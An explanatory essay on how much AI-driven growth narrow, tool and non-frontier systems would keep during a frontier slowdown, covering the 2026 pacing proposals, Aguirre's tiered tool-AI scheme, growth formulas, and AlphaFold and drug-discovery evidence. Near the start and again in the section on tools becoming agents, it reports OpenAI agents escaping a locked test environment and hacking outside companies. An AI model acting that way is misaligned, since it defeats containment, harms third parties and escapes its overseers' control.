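# Whether narrow and non-frontier AI capture most growth gains during a frontier slowdown

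## What a frontier slowdown stops and what it leaves running

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A frontier slowdown deliberately halts or slows the building of more capable ones, while existing models stay in use. Campaigners have asked for a slowdown since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies came to support some version of it. That raised the question of how much of the potential growth from AI the world would give up, alongside the question of safety.

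Some argue that a frontier slowdown would stop little, because firms have barely used the AI they already have. A columnist in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, cited a Stanford survey in which 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function, but the use of agents (AI that pursues a task over many steps with little or no human direction) stayed in single digits across almost every function. The columnist argued that if frontier development stopped tomorrow, companies would still have an enormous backlog of valuable uses for existing models. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers do not use the newest models anyway. However, the same article reports that the top 1 percent of businesses account for the vast majority of what companies pay the model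 developers, and those few may well want the newest models.

People on the other side can accept the whole backlog of unrealized gains from narrow and non-frontier AI. They argue that growth far above the historical rate requires general AI that works on its own, so a slowdown would keep the smaller gains but delay or forfeit the larger ones. The two sides often have different restrictions and time periods in mind.

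### The calls of 2026

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed a week later, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed it. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the aim as being able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

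In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan within hours.

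China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. One person PYMNTS interviewed thought that pulling back would let whoever kept going gain ground, and another attributed much of the alarm to hyperbole. By contrast, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify.

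By December nobody had halted frontier AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation instead. Anthropic's own delays are short. It moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It is also testing a 14-day wait after training each new model, during which staff may not use that model for research on the capabilities of the next. Amodei's proposed law would make this wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work. The blogger thezvi, who wants stronger limits, complained in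 *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei still had not said whether he would favour a full pause if every relevant party joined it.

So the actual brakes of 2026 ran to weeks or months, while much of the economic argument concerns halts of years.

### A halt, a ban on agents, and a ceiling

"Pause", "pacing" and "slowdown" cover at least three restrictions, and each leaves a different set of systems running.

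A halt on new frontier training freezes the best general model at its present level but leaves everything already on the market alone. *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Charlie_Guthmann, 2026), a short forum post, presents a thought experiment about what might continue. The weights (the learned parameters) of a model like Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra become public, and a team may use perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year to adjust them. Developers keep improving harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Engineers keep making the models cheaper to run, and firms keep reorganising around them. Some of this work would raise what the frozen models can do in practice. Charlie_Guthmann asks how far such a regime would lower GDP growth and capability growth over one year, five years or longer, but gives no estimate.

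A ban on autonomous general agents would apply at any capability level. A firm could no longer let even a mediocre old model run its purchasing unattended, but a developer could train a far stronger model than any that exists now, provided that a person directs and checks its work. Anyone drafting such a ban would face the hard question of how much direction and checking a system needs to count as a permitted tool. The ban would address the worry that harm comes from what a system may do on its own. Mayank Kejriwal, a professor at the University of Southern California, told PYMNTS that once a system can trigger workflows by itself, permissions and human approval matter more for safety than the model's raw capability. Judging by the Stanford survey, a ban would take away little of what most firms do with AI today. The losses would be almost entirely in future uses, which makes them hard to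 measure from present adoption.

A capability ceiling is an agreed upper limit on how capable new models may be. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also of November 30, gives the example of "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI suggests setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), and requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing similarly in *How to pace the US frontier*, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. A ceiling well above today's best model doesn't constrain developers until they reach it, while one at today's level amounts to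 a halt for as long as it stays there.

A halt, a ceiling and a ban on autonomous general agents stop different products. A halt or a ceiling permits an unsupervised agent that runs on a year-old model, but the ban forbids it. For a chatbot built on a model twice as good as today's best, with a lawyer checking every line it drafts, the ban allows it, a halt forbids it, and a ceiling allows it only if the limit is high enough.

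### Narrow, tool and non-frontier

The claim that little would be lost in a frontier slowdown relies on narrow AI, tool AI and non-frontier AI, all of which would still be permitted. People often treat these three categories as one.

"Narrow" describes scope: a narrow system works in one domain. A system that predicts protein structures, however well, cannot draft a contract. Narrow systems can also act without supervision, as a program that trades shares thousands of times a second does.

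An AI system is a tool if a person directs and checks its work. A supervised chatbot is therefore a tool, even if it runs on the newest frontier model. It is also general, since it will attempt almost any task that someone can put into words.

A "non-frontier" model is less capable than the leading models, but it can still be general. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a general model that trails the best American ones. When someone has it work through a long task without oversight, it acts as an agent rather than a narrow tool.

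A forecast of what "narrow AI" could add to growth does not directly cover supervised use of a frontier model, and evidence that office workers save time with a chatbot does not show what protein predictors are worth. A halt on frontier training leaves existing systems of all three kinds running, but it spares non-frontier models only for a limited time.

### How long the followers can keep improving

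Most open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a short way behind the frontier. The research institute Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measures differ somewhat. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores,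 and on December 3 it had Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the lag of Chinese models could widen to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips. It puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points on one widely used index and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. When the frontier is moving fast, a model can be many points behind the leader but only a few months behind in time.

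If every frontier developer stopped and the followers kept their pace, the followers would reach the halted frontier in roughly four to seven months. A restriction that applies to anyone at that level would then stop them too. Non-frontier models would therefore keep improving only for about as long as the lag lasts, and further gains would have to come from lower running costs, fine-tuning, better harnesses and wider use.

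The followers might well take longer than that, because part of their speed comes from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy the same training data months later at a fraction of the price, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The estimate draws on a calculation by IFP, an American think tank. The top US laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of roughly 13 months, and distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The article acknowledges that the evidence for the 6.5-month figure is thin, and its writer thinks the true benefit of following is somewhat larger. If these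 numbers are roughly right, a halt at the frontier would remove much of the help that followers rely on.

A halt that binds only some developers would slow the frontier's advance without stopping it. If only American companies halted, for example, a Chinese company would eventually pass them and become the frontier. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the American lead would survive more slowing than people commonly assume. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American development would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse methods to steal.

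### Levels, growth rates and the share that survives

Comparing a restricted economy with an unrestricted one requires distinguishing the level of output from its growth rate. If software makes the whole economy 10 percent more productive once every firm has adopted it, and adoption takes ten years, growth is about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to its old rate. The economy stays 10 percent larger than it would have been without the software, but the gap stops widening. A technology that kept speeding up invention would raise the growth rate, so the gap would widen every year. A fixed set of models gives a one-off gain, however widely firms adopt it, unless the models also speed up research.

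Economists describe output with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The textbook version is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α, usually about a third, is the weight on capital. A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Doubling K alone raises output by only about 26 percent (2 to the power of one third), and each further doubling takes twice as much new capital as the last. That is why, with a steady workforce, lasting growth in this model has to come from A. AI can enter the formula by raising A, when the same people and machines produce more. It can also enter by letting capital do the work of labour, and if it did all of that work, the limit on what capital can achieve alone would loosen.

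Estimates of growth from AI are very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. In an economy with two equally important tasks, each at a level of 1, AI might raise the first a hundredfold while the second stays the same. Output would then rise about thirtyfold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output would not quite double, however much of the first task AI performed, because the scarce second task limits the total.

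With output defined, "most of the gains" can have a definition as well. Choose a year. Let N be output in that year without AI, S output under the slowdown, and F output with no restriction. The retained share R is

R = (S − N) / (F − N)

or the gain from AI under the restriction, divided by the gain without it.

An invented example shows how much the formula's result depends on the choices that go into it. An economy's output starts at 100. It grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 3 percent under a frontier slowdown, as firms work through their backlog. Two forecasters disagree about growth with AI and no slowdown. The cautious one expects a steady 4 percent. The bold one expects new models to make no difference to output for five years, so that growth is the same 3 percent as under a slowdown, and then expects 10 percent.

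| Year | Without AI (N) | Slowdown (S) | No restriction, cautious (F) | No restriction, bold (F) | R, cautious | R, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110.4 | 115.9 | 121.7 | 115.9 | 49% | 100% |
| 10 | 121.9 | 134.4 | 148.0 | 186.7 | 48% | 19% |
| 20 | 148.6 | 180.6 | 219.1 | 484.3 | 45% | 10% |

The slowdown is the same in every row, and the economy does equally well under it whichever forecaster is right. Yet under the bold forecast, the slowdown loses none of the gain at five years and nine tenths of it at twenty. Adding up output over all twenty years, instead of using only the last year, gives a share of 14 percent under that forecast. The backlog that The National's columnist describes is relevant to S but doesn't settle F, which accounts for most of the disagreement over long horizons.

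If a slowdown is temporary, S can climb back towards F after developers resume, and the loss from the delay depends on how fast F was rising in the meantime. The signers of the July letter may have this kind of slowdown in mind. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes one of them, Dean Ball, as saying that he and most of the signers he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Such a slowdown loses nothing relative to today's pace. It loses something only relative to a path on which AI research speeds itself up unchecked, and the forecasters in the example could not agree whether that path leads to growth of 4 percent or 10.

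## The proposal to build AI tools instead of autonomous general AI

Dean Ball described a temporary slowdown followed by a return to fast progress. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants a restriction with no end date. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks governments to block the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence until developers can guarantee that such systems are safe and the public has had a real say in whether to build them. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work on its own, at or above the level of top experts. Superintelligence would go beyond what even large groups of experts can do.

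In the meantime developers would build tools, and Aguirre expects tools to deliver nearly everything people want from AI.

### Three properties and five tiers

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Much existing software is strong in one or two of these. A chess program plays better than any person but can't do anything else, and a self-driving car acts alone but only on the road. People combine all three, and an AI system that did so could replace them outright. Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from that combination. He suspects that many people have the same combination in mind when they talk about the value or dangers of AGI.

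His licensing scheme counts how many of the properties a system is strong in. It can require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to release, from tier 1 upwards.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
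| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, human control, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Anything above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A company could in principle get a licence to build AGI. Aguirre thinks nobody knows how to meet the conditions, so tier 3 would in practice be a ban until somebody does.

Regulation of this kind takes years, and Aguirre wants liability law to take effect sooner. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved they were at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it uses little computing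 power.

### What the computing caps allow

Aguirre would forbid developers to use more than 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train a model, or to run a system faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. The training cap is about fifty times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. No developer had reached it when he wrote in March 2025, so it still left some room for larger training runs. A cluster running at the speed limit would reach the training cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. By Aguirre's conversion, that cluster would have roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

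The speed cap's effect on the economy is harder to judge. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so a single system at the cap could handle as much text as 10,000 to 100,000 people. But he estimates that o3, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, needed about 10^20 FLOP per second to match a competent person's speed on a set of abstract puzzles. At that rate, a system at the cap could do the thinking of only one person. The cap applies to each connected system, so a country could still run many of them side by side.

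Better algorithms would make a fixed cap less restrictive every year. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance on image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. If general models improved at the same rate, a developer could do about a hundred times more with the same 10^27 FLOP after five years. Aguirre accepts that a fixed limit would not stay useful for long and would let an international agency lower it. The agency's decisions would matter a great deal for growth, because the permitted models would keep improving if it left the cap alone but would stop improving if it lowered the cap enough to cancel out each algorithmic gain.

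### How much Aguirre and Tegmark think would survive

Aguirre argues that, economically, "we may lose surprisingly little". He says that people have barely begun to use the systems they have, and that some of the most capable systems are narrow and take little computation to train. The protein predictor AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Developers working under a cap could use half their allowance on general abilities and the other half on making the model superhuman in a few fields. He also thinks science needs better instruments more than it needs artificial scientists, because the world already has millions of human scientists. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

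The passage contains no estimate of output or growth. The closest thing is a footnote quoting Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought that if developers built nothing bigger than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, what they already had would be "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth".

Webb, an economist, was giving his opinion on a different restriction, a limit on model size. He imagined plenty of further adjustment of models at that size, and nothing in the quotation rules out turning them into agents. He was optimistic about S, the slowdown term in the retained share, but didn't say how fast "incredible" growth would be. He also didn't address F, how fast the economy would grow without the limit.

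Aguirre gives some idea of F elsewhere in the essay. He says companies are drawn towards AGI by the prospect of winning a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion of annual output by automating human labour. Much of that would be income moving from workers to the owners of AI, which does not increase output. But the bold growth forecasts also depend on AI that can do a worker's whole job and that firms can copy cheaply. Tier 3 excludes that kind of AI, and Aguirre doesn't estimate what it would be worth. He does expect the tools to be economically powerful, and in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* he predicts "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even with the gates closed.

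Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar claim in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He thinks tool AI can do almost everything that people are now "excited about using AI for". His examples are medicine, safer roads, cleaner energy, customised education and cheaper goods. He thinks AGI would for now add little to what tools will provide, and that a beneficial version would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

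Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals. This includes autonomous cars, and it would include AGI once somebody learned to control it. Hardly any benefit that people could safely enjoy falls outside this category, so the claim is close to true by definition. In a 2025 talk he drew the line as Aguirre does, allowing tools with one or two of the three properties, according to a machine-written summary in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*. The 95 percent is the share of Americans who prefer such tools to superintelligence, not the share of economic value the tools would keep.

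He gives a size for the gains only once, writing that under his plan the United States and China would both become richer than today "by a much greater factor" than if either had expanded its dominance to the whole planet. If dominance means share of world output, the United States now has about a quarter, so expanding to the whole planet would be a fourfold increase, and he must mean much more than that. Growing fourfold takes 70 years at 2 percent a year. Doing so in the two decades he is willing to wait for AGI would require a little over 7 percent a year, which is transformative growth. He doesn't explain how AI tools would produce growth that fast.

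### Economists who prefer tools

Some economists favour AI tools for reasons largely unrelated to AI escaping human control. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI's potential as a collaborator, extending people's judgement, helping them learn faster and letting them take on new tasks, is as transformative as its capacity to automate work. They think firms underinvest in such AI because of misaligned incentives, habits formed around earlier choices, and an ideology that favours automation. They consider nine policy directions, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise.

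*Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. The three economists sort technologies into five types, and according to MIT Sloan, only the type that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. MIT Sloan gives the example of a data centre technician who now interprets streams of operating data while AI brings up relevant information and flags hazards.

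Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has called the ambition to build AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI". In a panel discussion that MIT Sloan wrote up, he also said that technology companies' business models don't fit the pro-worker approach. Most large AI vendors profit from automation and scale, and their general-purpose models are poorly suited to the particular needs of electricians or teachers.

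This gives tools a better economic defence than Aguirre or Tegmark offer. If firms neglect AI that works alongside people, policies that correct the neglect could leave the economy better off than an unrestricted market would, and the retained share could exceed 100 percent. But Acemoglu also expects little growth from unrestricted AI. According to Digital Today, he predicted before his Nobel prize that AI might raise US productivity slightly, and his view had hardly changed by May 2026. That forecast naturally leads him to think that little would be lost by restricting AI, a conclusion that someone who expects 10 percent growth has no reason to accept.

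Other economists have sharply criticized the idea. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, wrote that he shared the authors' hopes for technology but could not tell from their paper what pro-worker AI is. The think tank AEI's summary of his critique, *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), adds that a technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions and can't be planned in Washington. In July 2026 Acemoglu and other economists signed a statement urging policymakers to steer AI towards complementing people. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution replied that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

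Gans's complaint also matters for the tool proposal, because a tool isn't necessarily pro-worker. If a chatbot lets a beginner draft contracts as well as a senior lawyer, a person still directs and checks the work, but the senior lawyer's expertise has lost much of its value. Closing the gates to AGI would not by itself produce the pro-worker AI that Acemoglu and his co-authors want.

A separate argument is that generality was never the right goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, call AGI a flawed concept and doubt that even humans are truly general. If the best future systems are specialised, a rule against combining all three properties would sacrifice less than its critics fear.

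### Why tools tend to become agents

The dispute over tools and agents dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that a tool-like AGI was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that such a tool would not be easy to build and that developers might not choose to build it. The forum post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* recounts the exchange.

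In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen added an economic argument that AI confined to advising people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AI that acts. An agent does better at a task because it doesn't wait for a person to approve each step. It also learns better because it can choose what data to study, try things out and look up what it doesn't know, while a tool has only what people give it. Anyone using a tool therefore always has a reason to let it act on its own.

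Suppose a report takes an employee 60 minutes to write. With an AI tool she spends 15 minutes giving instructions and checking the draft, so she can produce four reports in the time one used to take. A better model may write the draft faster, but as long as she needs those 15 minutes, she can't produce more than four reports an hour. An agent that needs no checking has no such limit. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled the gap between an economy that uses AI tools and one that uses agents.

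A fourfold increase across all work would still be enormous, and it would match the minimum that Tegmark's comparison implies. But it would raise the level of output only once, and much physical work would speed up far less.

Checking also becomes harder to justify as models improve. Aguirre points out that an AI that gets each step right 97 percent of the time has only about an even chance of completing a 20-step task correctly. Few firms would leave such a system unsupervised. If it got each step right 99.9 percent of the time, it would complete the task correctly 98 percent of the time, and many firms would stop paying someone to check every step.

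The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits Gwern's prediction well for developers and less clearly for their customers. Aguirre himself wrote in 2025 that general AI had stayed tool-like largely because it was not competent enough to trust with complex actions, and that companies were shifting their efforts to autonomous agents. In 2026 Tegmark called passive chatbots "so yesterday" in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, while describing OpenAI's escaped agent, which had worked at its task for four and a half days. Developers build agents because it makes business sense and users want them, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to a book on the dangers of superintelligence.

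Programming is a likely place for people to hand over whole tasks, since a developer can test a program without reading every line. In Tegmark's own research on what he calls "VeriCoding", a person writes a specification and AI produces both the code and a formal proof that the code meets it, so the person no longer checks how the program works. The Web Summit summary gives a success rate of 96 percent. Anthropic's 14-day wait also suggests that its staff would otherwise use a new model for capabilities research immediately, though not that the model would work unattended.

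The Stanford survey of AI use showed that most businesses are much further behind. Acemoglu sees today's agents as closer to tools that supplement workers than to replacements. Low adoption so far is weak evidence against Gwern's argument, because firms may be waiting for agents to become reliable. The survey can't show whether firms will keep people in the loop once they no longer have to.

Aguirre and Tegmark would use regulation to steer firms towards tools. Aguirre expects that if executives are liable for disasters, companies will leave full AGI alone until they can make it trustworthy, and that the safe harbours will draw investment towards tools. Tegmark compares AGI to a drug that regulators have not yet approved, whose maker has a strong incentive to prove it safe. These rules would be easier to enforce than rules on most software because only a few companies make advanced chips,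 and Aguirre would build controls into the hardware.

The chip controls, however, can limit only how much computing a system uses. Turning a permitted model into an agent with a better harness takes little extra training and may stay well under both caps. Regulators would have to rely on liability and licensing in that case. Those rules might work against a large company selling agents openly, but they would be much harder to enforce against a small firm adapting an open-weight model on its own servers.

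Even if the law holds, it leaves Gwern's economic point unanswered. Strict liability wouldn't be needed to keep firms away from agents if agents were no more useful than tools. Acemoglu's argument is a partial answer, since a firm may profit from replacing its workers even when the whole economy gains little. High demand for agents therefore doesn't prove that society would lose much without them, though the loss could still be large.

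### Where the line falls

Aguirre's definitions and examples settle some cases quickly and leave others open.

| Product | Strong in | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Intelligence | Allowed |
| Self-driving car | Autonomy | Allowed under existing vehicle rules |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Generality | Allowed |
| Modest personal assistant that acts on its own | Autonomy, generality | Allowed with audits |
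| Expert-level chatbot whose user checks each answer | Generality, intelligence, perhaps autonomy | Unclear |
| Coding assistant on an expert-level model, with a programmer approving each change | Generality, intelligence, perhaps autonomy | Unclear |
| The same model writing and releasing code unattended | All three | Barred without a tier 3 licence |
| Expert-level open-weight model | All three, once someone adds a harness | Probably barred |

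Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can do many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". The unclear cases depend on how regulators would apply that last phrase. A coding assistant is a tool in the ordinary sense if a programmer approves every change, and Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants among his examples of tool AI. But if the underlying model could run unattended after a few hours of work on its harness, it seems to meet his definition of strong autonomy. He admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what action to take, but either would make the tools less useful.

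If regulators judged systems by how people use them, firms could keep supervised versions of the best models and would lose only the work they might have delegated. Most current uses would survive, and the loss would depend on how valuable delegation becomes. If regulators instead judged systems by what they could easily become, expert-level general models would need a tier 3 licence even with a person checking every line, and firms would fall back on weaker general models and specialised systems. If the rule also covered models already on the market, the economy could end up with less capable AI than under a halt on new training, which would let firms keep every model they already use.

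## Specialised AI in science and medicine

AlphaFold, Aguirre's main example of a capable narrow system, would stay legal under his rules. Economists have had five years to study its effects.

### What AlphaFold changed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which strongly influences what the protein does in a cell. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Scientists had found about 130,000 shapes since the 1970s, out of hundreds of millions of known proteins. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. At a 2020 contest it scored nearly 90 on a scale where 90 is considered as good as an experiment. Winners before 2018 had rarely scored above 40. DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for free in July 2021, and a year later the collection covered more than 200 million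 proteins.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated AlphaFold's release as a natural experiment. Its predictions added little for proteins whose structures had already been found in the laboratory, but gave all the others their first structure. They compared the growth of research on the two groups, covering 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and leaving out papers that only reported structures. The groups followed parallel trends before the release. Afterwards, papers on the newly covered proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the rest, and the gap reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Because this is a relative measure, it shows that biologists changed what they study, but not whether they wrote more papers in total.

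Laboratories have continued to solve protein structures at about the same rate with AlphaFold's help, although many people expected its predictions to replace laboratory work. The most common way to interpret X-ray data on a protein starts from a similar, already solved structure. Proteins without a known relative used to be about 40 percentage points less likely to be solved this way, but the gap has fallen below ten points because a predicted structure can serve as the starting point. In a preprint covering 245,396 structures, *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found that the share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release.

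Sun and colleagues explain this with a ratio, a project's chance of success with the tool divided by its chance without it. Suppose AlphaFold raises the chance of success from 80 to 88 percent for a familiar protein and from 10 to 30 percent for an obscure one. The ratio is 1.1 for the familiar protein and 3 for the obscure one, so some researchers will switch to obscure proteins. A tool that helped most where data were already plentiful would push researchers toward familiar ones.

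*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) reports the largest effects on output, based on 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 percent more structures than comparable colleagues, but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, which the Innovation Growth Lab describes as independent. The study matches researchers on their earlier records, but the output of scientists who adopt a new tool early may have been rising anyway.

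The 45 percent and Hill and Stein's flat total can both be right. According to Sun and colleagues, about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold. If the scientists behind that fifth would otherwise have produced a third fewer structures, the total rose by only about 7 percent. Ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide an increase that small.

### From protein to drug

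AlphaFold's measured effect is weaker in research closer to medicine. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so Hill and Stein also counted published tests of whether candidate molecules bind to each protein. They found no increase for the newly covered proteins in the three years after the release. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished. Still, Hill and Stein think knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to start a drug project. Scientists must also know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, and learning that takes experiments in cells and animals. A US government programme estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them.

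Ampudia Vicente and Richardson are more positive, finding that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. However, researchers who adopted it saw no such increase across their work as a whole, and the pair's institute calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years. Scientists identify a protein to target, find and improve a molecule that acts on it, then test the molecule in animals and finally in people. AlphaFold and similar systems help with the target and the molecule. If those stages take five years out of twelve and AI makes them ten times faster, the whole process would take seven and a half years. Patients would get each drug four and a half years sooner, a large benefit, but the number of new drugs a year would rise only if companies also tested more candidates or if fewer candidates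 failed.

Early evidence on drug failure rates is encouraging for safety and unclear for effectiveness. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I, the small trials that mainly test safety. Twenty-one succeeded, well above the industry's historical average. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, about the usual rate. Ten trials are too few to settle much, but the pattern makes sense. AI can design a molecule that the body tolerates, but whether blocking a particular protein cures the disease depends on biology that researchers may not yet understand.

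Insilico Medicine used AI to help choose both the target and the molecule for its drug rentosertib, so the drug's trials test both uses. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients with a fatal scarring of the lungs, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Only about 18 patients took that dose, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

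Regulators can shorten the slow stages without any AI. Scientists first reported the structure of a key HIV protein in 1989, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved saquinavir, a drug that blocks it, in 1995. Hill and Stein say the process took six years because the AIDS epidemic had led agencies to speed up their reviews. They call clinical trials "a formidable bottleneck" and doubt that even vast improvements in the earlier stages of drug development would guarantee many more approvals soon.

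### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters can check a forecast against next week's weather, without the equivalent of a clinical trial. Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, tested GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on about four decades of past weather. It beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip, while the conventional system needs a supercomputer. The European Centre began running an AI model of its own alongside the conventional one in February 2025.

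Those figures measure accuracy and cost. Better forecasts should raise output somewhat by helping farmers choose when to sow and power companies plan for wind and sun, but forecasting is a small input to most production.

AlphaFold and GraphCast each solved a problem that people could state exactly, and learned from decades of records that others had collected for different purposes. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson similarly conclude that AI can unlock progress on a bottleneck problem that is clearly defined and has existing data. Most work, in science or outside it, doesn't meet these conditions. For example, narrow systems have no archive of a million correctly run factories or well-judged research programmes to learn from.

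### General models move into the laboratory

Narrow systems still make the predictions in both fields. But the scientific claims that drew the most attention in 2026 came from general models, which choose what to examine, run the software and interpret the results.

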